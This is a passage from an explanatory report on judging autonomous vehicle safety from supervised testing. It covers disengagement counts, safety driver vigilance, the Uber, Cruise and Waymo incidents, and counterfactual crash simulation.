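Their other objection would apply even if every disengagement were a real failure and drivers caught them all. A downward trend over many software updates does not mean that each update was an improvement, and the version about to drive alone may be worse than the trend suggests. Suppose earlier versions point to one dangerous failure every 100,000 miles, but the latest update has introduced a fault that makes it one every 10,000. If the fleet drives 5,000 miles with the new version before the company decides whether to remove the drivers, there is about a 61 percent chance that no failure will occur and the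 forecast will still look good.

To rely on the trend, a company would need separate evidence that no update makes the system more dangerous. It could test each new version in simulation and against a library of past failures before release. Zhao and colleagues thought this might help, but said that no one had yet devised a sound argument of this kind and that it might not be feasible. They were more open to using a forecast as one input to a cautious statistical assessment, provided someone had first removed the spurious events and checked that the forecast's high-confidence predictions usually came true.

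### What disengagements are useful for

Disengagements are still useful to engineers. Zhao and colleagues accept that many are near misses, and engineers can learn from a near miss before anyone gets hurt. For this purpose, the cause of a disengagement matters more than the total count. Banerjee and colleagues attributed about 44 percent of disengagements to faults in perception, such as failing to detect a traffic light, and about 20 percent to poor planning and control. A developer can use figures like these to decide where to assign its engineers. It can also recreate the scene of a disengagement in simulation and vary it to test whether a fix works more generally.

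Forecasts also help a company plan. If the next tenfold reduction will take another 9 million miles, the company can decide whether to pay for them or look for a cheaper way to find faults. An error in the forecast would mostly waste money, but the same error could kill people if the company used the forecast to decide whether to remove the driver.

A high disengagement count can be good evidence that a system is not ready. In the year to November 2016, Mercedes-Benz had a disengagement every two miles, and across the two reporting periods its system initiated nearly half of them. A car that hands control back that often cannot run a taxi service without a driver, however cautious its test drivers are. A low count is much weaker evidence of readiness, because easy roads, tolerant test drivers or selective reporting can produce one.

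### What replaced the disengagement count

Under California's new rules, a company testing with a driver must report each time the driver takes over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines this as a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving on a sustained basis. The definition includes degraded performance.

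The reports are monthly rather than annual, and the requirement began 120 days after the regulations took effect. Each entry gives the time, coordinates and cause. A company applying to test without a driver must also submit its total for the previous year and explain what led to each failure, so the count is now part of the case for removing the safety driver.

The new measure deals with one of the old problems. If a driver takes over because a cyclist looks nervous, and nothing is wrong with the car, the company doesn't have to report it. This removes most of f from the algebra above, so cautious drivers no longer make a system look unreliable, and companies have less reason to discourage caution.

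The new reporting rule may exclude some takeovers that the old one covered. Suppose a car's sensors and computers are all working, but it misjudges a cyclist's path and starts to turn across it, and the safety driver brakes. Under the old rule, the company had to report the takeover because it was needed for safety. Under the new rule, the company must report it only if the misjudgment counts as a malfunction. The rule's reference to degraded performance supports a broad reading, as does its list of possible causes, which includes construction and the actions of other road users. But a company could argue that the software ran as designed and made a poor choice. On that reading, the reports would leave out the mistakes that matter most once there is no safety driver to correct them.

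So companies still have discretion, though over a different question. Cruise's stop behind the taco truck would remain debatable, since the company could say the car was still processing the situation and had not failed. The same stop would be easier to classify in driverless testing, because the company would have to report it if someone had to retrieve or drive the car.

The problem with routes also remains. The coordinates will show where each failure happened, to within about 10 metres. But calculating a failure rate for city streets also requires the number of miles driven on them, and the mileage reports, as the California DMV describes them, give only monthly totals for each type of permit.

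The incentive to report less has moved from the driver to the engineer who classifies the event afterwards. The regulations block one way of lowering the count by requiring companies to report a failure regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened. The California DMV can also check reported failures by demanding technical data, including steering and braking commands, from up to 30 seconds before the failure, but it may not learn of a takeover that the company never classed as a failure. Separate reports of hard braking might reveal some of these takeovers, but they cover only braking in autonomous mode, and a safety driver who hits the brakes has usually just switched that mode off.

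## How reliably do safety drivers catch the system's mistakes?

Judging a system from its supervised crash record requires knowing how often safety drivers catch its mistakes, but no single rate fits every fleet. The rate depends on how much time the driver gets to respond to a mistake and whether the driver is watching the road when it happens.

### The steps of a takeover

A safety driver has to notice that something is wrong, judge whether the car will deal with it, decide whether to brake or steer, and then move the pedal or the wheel. The car then needs time to slow down or change course.

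*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on drivers who take control when the car asks them to. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent. Takeover time averaged 1.14 seconds in 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, and 2.72 seconds in 520 cases from the research literature. Much of that research used simulators, and many participants were reading or talking on the phone, whereas a manufacturer's test drivers are supposed to be ready.

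These averages poorly predict how often drivers catch mistakes, because some takeovers take much longer than average. Average takeover times in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. If a mistake leaves two seconds to respond, a driver who averages 1.14 seconds will still sometimes be too late.

Most of the variation in response time seems to come from judging the situation and deciding what to do. Liang and colleagues note that the time people need to get their hands and feet ready changes little between situations. In one experiment they cite, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to respond to an audible request to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, presumably because they had more to take in before acting.

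The danger can also keep growing after the driver takes over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 6,206 takeovers by people using Level 2 driver assistance on real roads. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 percent of these cases, the time to collision (the number of seconds until impact if both vehicles hold their speed) reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

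A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake by itself has less time left to brake. Wang and Zhou's data cannot show what share of the system's mistakes drivers catch, because they include only takeovers and leave out any mistake that a driver missed.

### Mistakes that come without a warning

These takeover times, like the reaction times in California's disengagement reports, are measured from a request to take over. But test drivers often get no request, because the software doesn't detect its own mistake. Researchers call this a silent failure. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) summarizes several experiments on these failures. In one, when the lane-keeping system failed silently, drivers who were busy with something else responded more slowly and strayed out of their lane more often. In another, drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving manually.

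Experiments of this kind probably overstate how reliably people would catch mistakes in a real test fleet. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the car headed for a collision with a motorcycle in every automated trial, and the researchers had warned participants that the system was still in development and might cause collisions. Someone who expects a failure on every drive has good reason to keep watching, while a safety driver may go for months without seeing a dangerous failure.

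### How attention fades

Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the 1940s. In Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and tried to report its occasional double steps. They missed about 15 percent of the double steps in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more than a quarter after that.

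Lisanne Bainbridge applied such findings to industrial control rooms in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that engineers automate a process partly because they think people are unreliable, but then ask a person to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for long when very little happens. The operator also loses skill through lack of practice, yet has to step in when something has gone wrong and the task is harder than usual.

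People also watch less closely when they trust the automation, which researchers call automation complacency. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people manual tasks in a simulated cockpit while software monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. People caught about a third of the missed faults when the software's reliability stayed constant, and about 82 percent when it rose and fell. Test drivers whose car performs consistently well face conditions similar to those with constant reliability, although they have one main task rather than several.

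### The Tempe crash

The crash that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 involved a silent failure and an inattentive driver. The car was a Volvo that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with its own automated driving system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and camera footage. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

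| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", vehicle and bicycle; never predicts that she will cross the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognizes an emergency; holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
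| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to plan a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The Uber car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians there. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path.

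Uber had deliberately left emergencies to the safety driver. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to, so when a situation called for very hard braking, the software delayed it for one second. The driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the software gave no alert when the delay began. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash, the software would not brake hard to soften the impact either. Uber also had Volvo's own automatic braking switched off in autonomous mode, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

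The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

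The Uber safety driver had completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode, had no reprimands and had earned a performance award. But Uber seldom reviewed the videos from its in-car cameras, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. When supervisors did look at videos between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the company's phone policy.

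Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one at the wheel and one in the passenger seat recording notable events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for recording events and removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this gave the driver more to do and left the driver as the only observer. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it went back to two people and added a camera that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds.

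The fleet's earlier record showed little sign of the problem. Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. In one of the others, the safety driver swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Test drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians, so they may well have been making up for the software's weakness in ways the crash record didn't show.

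### Why a better system can make a worse monitor

Citing earlier research, the NTSB reported that people are worse at detecting failures when the automation seldom fails. In Tempe, the car had last prompted the driver to take control more than 19 minutes before the crash. She might have put her phone away if the car had prompted her to take over every two minutes.

Better software may also slow the response of a driver who never looks away. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a driver may see the danger but wait too long to intervene, trusting the car to handle it.

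The table uses invented catch rates to show what could happen to a crash record if drivers catch a smaller share of mistakes as the software improves. Crashes are per million miles and exclude any that the driver causes.

| Software version | Potential crashes (h) | Catch rate (q) | Crashes with a safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 97.5% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 10 | 95.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 4 | 88.5% | 0.46 |
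| 4 | 2 | 77.5% | 0.45 |

By version 4, the system is ten times safer than version 1, but the supervised crash rate has fallen by only a tenth. A safety driver who covers 20,000 miles a year would face a potential crash every two and a half years with version 1 and every 25 years with version 4, so attention might slip. A bad update could then make the system twice as dangerous while barely changing the record. If h doubled to 4 and the extra mistakes made drivers more alert again, the supervised rate would return to 0.46.

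The catch rate can fall even if drivers stay equally alert, because engineers may first fix the mistakes that are easiest to catch. Suppose a system makes ten mistakes per million miles, each of which would cause a crash if the driver didn't catch it. Eight develop slowly, and drivers catch 98 percent of them. Two are sudden, and drivers catch half. With a driver supervising, the system has 1.16 crashes per million miles. If engineers then eliminate seven of the slow mistakes, the crash rate without a driver falls from 10 to 3 per million miles, but the rate with a driver falls only to 1.02, and the catch rate drops from 88 to 66 percent.

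The direction of these effects is well supported, but their strength among safety drivers is uncertain, partly because much of the evidence on complacency comes from simulations, aviation and air traffic control. Companies can also counteract complacency with shorter shifts, a second person or a camera that checks where the driver is looking. Streaming a television show is more deliberate than the slow loss of attention Mackworth measured, although the NTSB treated the driver's distraction as a typical effect of complacency.

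### What safety drivers miss

In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, which runs robotaxis in Dallas on Uber's platform and tests in Austin. The opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2026), counts 16 crashes, one with an alleged minor injury, in a fleet of about 200 vehicles. In every crash, the automated system was driving with a safety driver in the driver's seat. Videos showed cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for stopped or slow traffic, and hitting stationary objects that stuck out into the lane.

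Avride replied that most of its cars had been moving slowly and that other road users had triggered many of the events, according to Carrier Management (2026). That may be right, and perhaps no driver could have prevented some of the crashes. But an attentive person can often anticipate a collision with a stationary object or stopped traffic.

Avride explained the lane changes more specifically when it recalled its software in August. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), submitted by Avride, refers to 21 incidents rather than 16. It describes cars that could veer or merge toward a vehicle in the next lane with little warning, leaving the safety driver "inadequate time to intervene effectively". Safety drivers may catch few mistakes like these even when they are watching closely.

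Avride's overall catch rate can't be calculated from the 16 crashes alone, because the number of mistakes its drivers caught is not public. The rate would be 90 percent if the drivers prevented 144 other crashes, but 50 percent if they prevented only 16. Avride used its disengagement and near-miss records in its own review, so it probably has the data to estimate the rate.

Avride's updates between January and March restricted the car's sideways movements, which should reduce the number of mistakes. A July update added a collision warning for the safety driver, which should increase the share of mistakes the driver catches. Both changes could lower the supervised crash rate, but the warning would no longer help once the driver is removed.

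National data show a similar pattern. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) presents NHTSA's analysis of crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which an automated driving system was engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. Its yearly percentages imply roughly 400 crashes of cars and other light vehicles with a safety driver on board. In about two-thirds of them, the automated system was still engaged at impact.

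Many of those crashes are weak evidence about the driver's alertness, because someone else ran into the test car. Crashes in which a test vehicle drove into an object, an animal, a pedestrian or a parked vehicle are more informative. There were 38 with a safety driver on board. The system was still engaged in 21 of them, and in another 10 the driver had deliberately switched it off before the crash. Espeland also counted 10 crashes in which a supervised test vehicle sideswiped another vehicle travelling in the same direction. In eight of these, the driver had deliberately switched the system off, so either the driver took over too late or the takeover itself caused the contact.

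### When safety drivers step in

*Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) analyzed 183 interventions by safety drivers during training at Vay, a company whose staff drive cars in Las Vegas remotely from a control room. A safety driver in the car supervised each of 25 trainees over a total of 14,292 kilometres, so the safety drivers were correcting another person's mistakes rather than a computer's. They stepped in about once every 78 kilometres.

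The most common reason for intervening, at 38 percent, was that the trainee had failed to respond in time to other road users or obstacles. Of these interventions, 61 percent happened below 6 miles an hour, often at junctions. Another 22 percent of all interventions involved a car about to leave its lane, usually to the left, and 19 percent involved late braking for signs. About 8 percent came as a traffic light turned red, and nearly two-thirds of those happened above 19 miles an hour, when there was less time to decide.

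Trainees told the safety driver what they were about to do, and the safety driver took over if the car did something else. Knowing the plan makes it easier to judge whether the car is making a mistake. In nearly all the late-braking cases among the least experienced trainees, the trainee had called out the sign or signal but had not braked hard enough. A safety driver in an automated car may have to infer the software's plan from how the car moves.

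Interventions fell sharply over a trainee's first 400 kilometres and then levelled off. Hans and Adamy attribute this to learning, which is very plausible for someone new to driving from a screen. But safety drivers may also have relaxed with trainees they had come to trust, and the two effects cannot be separated using the count of interventions. The study covers only interventions that the researchers judged appropriate, and they could not establish whether each one had prevented real danger. It does not report how many mistakes the safety drivers missed, so we cannot tell from it what share they caught.

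### The driver's seat and the passenger seat

Where the person sits also affects the catch rate, because it determines which controls they can reach and how quickly. Uber told its test drivers to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake. A safety monitor in the passenger seat may have to reach for a stop button. If reaching takes an extra half second, a car going 45 miles an hour travels another 33 feet.

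How much a monitor's limited controls matter depends on the mistake. Hard braking alone would have prevented the Tempe crash, so an attentive monitor could have prevented it with a button that applied the brakes fully, but not with one that only switched off the automation. When a car veers into the next lane, as Avride's did, the best response is often to steer back, and a stop button may leave the car stopped across two lanes.

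Tesla started with passenger-seat monitors in Austin and safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area, so the share of the system's mistakes that they caught could have differed between the two places even with identical software. An analyst who pooled the miles from both places would get an average over two kinds of backup.

Putting a second monitor beside the safety driver, as Uber originally did, should raise the share of mistakes caught. If each person independently missed 10 percent of mistakes, both would miss the same mistake only 1 percent of the time. The real share is probably higher, because they look through the same windscreen and have watched the same car perform well, and each may count on the other to pay attention.

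## Which failures appear only after the driver has left?

A company that knew exactly how many mistakes its safety drivers caught would still not know n, the number of crashes that arise only when no human is present. Supervised testing tends to miss these failures for two reasons. First, a driver who corrects a mistake also prevents its consequences, so nobody learns how the system would handle them. Second, drivers do jobs that nobody records, such as looking under the car after a collision or moving it out of a fire engine's way. Some of the harm that follows when nobody does those jobs, such as a delayed ambulance, isn't a crash and so wouldn't be counted in n.

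### How a correction hides what would have happened next

Suppose a car on a freeway drifts toward a row of cones. A safety driver steers it back to the middle of the lane, and the software resumes from a position it has handled thousands of times. Without the driver, the car might pass between two cones and reach a stretch with no lane markings and workers on foot, where it is more likely to make another mistake. The supervised record includes the intervention but not the mistakes that might have followed without it.

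Researchers met a similar problem in imitation learning, which trains a machine to copy an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a learner that makes T decisions in a row, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the chance that the learner chooses differently from the expert, measured only in situations that arise when the expert is in control. When the learner then acts alone, its total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as:

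εT²

The T² appears because one early mistake can make every later decision wrong. The chance that the learner has made a mistake by step t is roughly εt, and adding that up over T steps gives about εT²/2.

Under better conditions, the extra cost is at most uεT, which grows only in proportion to T. Here ε is the learner's error rate in the situations its own actions produce, and u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is small.

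The table shows the expected number of bad steps for three learners that each make one mistake per thousand decisions (ε = 0.001).

| Decisions in a row (T) | A mistake spoils one step | A mistake spoils five steps | A mistake spoils every later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 18.8 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 70.5 |

At ten decisions a second, 400 decisions take 40 seconds. If an expert corrected every mistake after one step, all three learners would produce the figures in the first results column, and a tester could not tell which would be dangerous without the expert.

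The analogy with road testing is only partial. A supervised car drives itself most of the time, so its test miles include many of its own small errors and recoveries. Testing misses only what would have happened if the driver had not stepped in. εT² is also an upper bound that some problems reach, not a forecast. A car that stops safely after its first mistake will not make a hundred more, so the number of errors depends heavily on whether the software detects that it should stop.

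Ross and colleagues' remedy was to let the learner act, ask the expert what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and train the learner on the answers. They tried this in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros., where mistakes hurt nobody. On a public road, the safety driver is there to keep the car from continuing after a dangerous mistake.

Waymo's recent trouble with freeway construction may be an example of this gap. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California barred Waymo's cars from freeways from 11 November 2026, after three of them entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then issued a recall because its cars could enter a closed freeway lane and continue driving in it, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software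 recalls covering its robotaxis*. Supervised testing could reveal that a car enters closures, but it would reveal little about how the car behaves farther in, because a safety driver would normally steer out at the first cones. It is unclear from public accounts whether Waymo's test drivers had already been correcting this mistake.

### The driver's uncounted jobs

Safety drivers also do much of a driver's ordinary work. They follow a police officer's hand signals when these contradict the traffic light, back up to let an ambulance through, and drive the car home if its computer fails. An intervention log may include some of these acts, but not how long the car would have been stuck without them. The California DMV counts a vehicle as immobilized only if it is driverless, so it does not count a stalled car that a safety driver moves.

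A stalled car can block a lane for much longer when there is no driver inside to move it. Suppose the same software stalls once every 10,000 miles, with or without a safety driver. A safety driver clears the lane in 10 seconds, while a field crew takes 20 minutes to reach a driverless car. Over a million miles, the supervised cars would block lanes for a total of about 17 minutes and the driverless cars for about 33 hours.

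In San Francisco, complaints about stranded Cruise robotaxis began almost as soon as the service opened in summer 2022, and Smart Cities Dive reported accusations that the cars interfered with emergency vehicles. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire truck, injuring the robotaxi's passenger, and the California DMV asked Cruise to scale back.

Supervised testing revealed part of the problem in 2017, when Cruise's test cars stopped behind a taco truck and a bus. But the safety drivers ended those stops, so nobody could see how long the cars would have blocked the lane or whether a firefighter could have moved them. Without comparable counts from supervised driving, it is also unclear whether the driverless cars stalled more often or only for longer.

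### Cruise's October 2023 crash

The driver also has to deal with the aftermath of a crash. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The Cruise car hit the woman at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after impact. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

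The software had misjudged where the pedestrian was and classified the crash as a side impact, so it tried to pull over out of traffic when it should have stayed still. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the software would normally have let it stop, but Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane. The car stopped because the trapped woman's body resisted its movement, causing a mismatch in wheel speeds that triggered a shutdown. Otherwise, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

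This sequence resembles the compounding errors in Ross and colleagues' theorem, because the first misjudgment led to a manoeuvre that was dangerous only with a person under the car. Cruise had designed the manoeuvre as a safety measure to bring the car to a stable stop, or minimal risk condition.

Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argues that the software should have needed their permission before moving a car that had probably just hit someone.

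Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. Koopman is more critical of the software, pointing out that the car could have avoided her completely if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane. There is less room for disagreement about the dragging. Exponent judged that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

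Supervised road testing would almost certainly not have revealed the faulty response. This was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of Cruise's driving, and a safety driver would probably have been pressing the brake before the car stopped. The record would then have shown a collision and a takeover, with no sign that the software was about to pull over.

Simulation or a track test with a dummy could have exposed the fault if someone had thought of the scenario. After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations to find out when the fault could recur. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers 950 driverless systems and software dating back to October 2021. It is still unknown whether Cruise had tested for anything similar before the crash, because Quinn Emanuel and Exponent both put its safety engineering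 practices outside the scope of their reviews.

Minor crashes in supervised testing might also have provided a clue. After each one, engineers could have compared the type of impact the software detected with what actually happened. They could also have checked what the software planned to do next, even if the driver had prevented it.

### The December 2025 power cut

Once a car has nobody on board, its main human help is remote assistance. A safety driver attends to one car, but a remote team serves a whole fleet. This is affordable because cars usually need help at different times, but it can fail when something makes them all need help at once.

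On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote assistance a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. In a filing to state regulators, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable difficulty until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above normal and answers slowed, leaving some cars waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes later.

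Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside assistance. It cautioned that this total includes stops with other causes, such as congestion. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. It also counted at least 63 cars that someone had to retrieve, and reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

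A shared team can fall behind quickly. Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how many remote operators it has for its fleet, so this example uses invented figures. Suppose ten operators serve 800 cars and each request takes 30 seconds. The team can then answer 1,200 requests an hour.

| | Ordinary day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| How often a moving car asks for help | Every 2 hours | Every 10 minutes |
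| Requests per hour if all 800 cars are moving | 400 | 4,800 |
| Cars stopped for help at any moment | About 3 | About 600 |
| Typical time from request to answer | About 30 seconds | About 30 minutes |

A waiting car sends no more requests, so the queue stops growing when only 200 cars are still moving. Those 200 send 1,200 requests an hour, which is as many as the team can answer. The other 600 cars are waiting, and the team takes half an hour to work through them. Twice as many assistants would shorten the wait to about ten minutes. If each car instead asked for help only once every 40 minutes, the team could roughly keep up without extra staff.

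Real cars can be even harder to clear, because they get in each other's way. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each car separately.

Supervised driving could not have produced this queue of confirmation requests, because a safety driver at a dark signal can look both ways and go. But it could have shown how often cars asked for confirmation, and Waymo could have used that number to estimate the load on its remote team in a power cut. Waymo could also have run a drill that sent the team thousands of simulated requests.

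The cars mostly drove well. CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025) reproduces a company statement that Waymo cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and was adapting them to a larger fleet, according to Reuters' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). Testing one car at a time would not have revealed that a rule meant as a precaution in a small fleet had become a hazard in a large one. Koopman and another robotaxi specialist, Missy Cummings, told Reuters that operators should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

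Waymo has since added an alert for surges in help requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. That shortens the queue but leaves more decisions to the software. Remote driving might also help free stuck cars, though remotely driven cars have crashed.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around the front of the bus and along its side while students were getting off. Nobody was in the car to intervene. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened a federal investigation, notes that Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July. The agency thought similar incidents had very likely occurred.

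This fault could not have shown up in the 100 million miles, because it first appeared in a software release dated 20 August. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. Zhao and colleagues had warned that the latest update may be worse than the versions that produced the safety record.

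A safety driver testing the August release could have seen the fault, because the car visibly moved off too early. The chance of seeing it depends on how far Waymo drove the release under supervision. Police issued 12 citations related to the fault while the release was in use. The fleet drove about two million miles a week for roughly nine weeks, so there was about one citation per 1.5 million miles. If the fault appeared only that often, a supervised trial of 100,000 miles would have had about a 6 percent chance of encountering it.

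The true odds were probably better, because police don't witness every violation. The Austin school district alone documented 19, some after Waymo had begun installing a fix. A staged test with a real bus would have been a more efficient way to look for the fault than general driving. The recall report mentions that Waymo validated the fix but doesn't describe how it tested the August release around school buses, so it is unclear whether safety drivers missed the fault or never had a chance to see it.

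None of the incidents in the recall involved a collision, so an analyst who looked only at crashes would have found nothing wrong with the August release, even after the drivers had gone.

Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025 and believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. The Austin district reported five more violations that month (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

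In one later incident, a remote assistant made the decisive mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January and asked remote assistance whether the bus had active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so a safety driver might have made the same mistake, even with a direct view of the lights. A company can learn from supervised testing how often remote staff give wrong answers only if they answer the car's questions during those tests, with the safety driver there to catch their errors.

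In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether a recall had fixed their school bus safety violations. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that the total number of incidents is not public and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

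The fact that most of the incidents came after the fix does not by itself show that the fix failed. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and NHTSA's investigation continued for nearly a year afterwards. Even a much lower rate of violations after the fix could therefore have produced most of the incidents. Some of the later violations may also have had other causes, such as wrong answers from remote staff. To judge the fix, NHTSA would need to know how many school buses Waymo's cars met before and after it, and what caused each violation.

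## Can simulation show what would have happened without the driver?

When a safety driver takes over, the car's log contains everything its sensors recorded up to that moment. A company can load the log into a simulator, leave out the takeover and let the software carry on driving. This method, called counterfactual simulation, is meant to estimate how many crashes the driver prevented, which a supervised crash record doesn't show.

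Google included such an estimate in its first disengagement report to California, which covered September 2014 to November 2015. Its test cars drove 424,331 miles on public roads and had 341 reportable disengagements. The 13 simulated collisions mentioned earlier come to about one every 33,000 miles. All 13 came from the 69 safety takeovers. The other 272 disengagements were failures of the technology, which are harder to simulate because the simulation has to reproduce the failure too.

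Fortune (2016) contrasted the disengagement report with Google's crash record, which then listed 17 accidents, with Google "never at fault". The crash record included none of those 13.

### From the log to a simulated crash

Waymo's 2020 paper on its driving around Phoenix gives the fullest public account of the method. Schwall and colleagues started each simulation with the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration at the moment of disengagement, along with the recorded sensor data. They then ran the software version that had been driving the car to calculate where the car would have gone. A newer version would have given misleading results, because Waymo's engineers had already used these disengagements to improve it.

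The next step is to check whether the car's simulated path overlaps with anyone else's recorded path. An overlap is only a possible collision, because the other road users were responding to what the safety driver did. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian standing near a crosswalk. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the simulation, the software keeps slowing the car. The car behind had no reason to brake in real life, so its recorded path runs through the simulated Waymo.

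Where paths overlap, the researchers replace the other road user's recorded movements with those of a simulated person, who notices something unexpected, takes some time to respond, and then brakes or swerves as hard as a human could. Waymo uses different models for different road users, such as heavy trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, and calibrates them with recordings of real collisions and near-collisions.

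If the paths still meet, the event counts as a simulated contact. The researchers then grade its severity by what the car hit, how fast and at what angle. The scale runs from S0, where they expect no injury, to S3, where critical injuries are possible. S1 means at least a 10 percent chance of a minor injury or worse.

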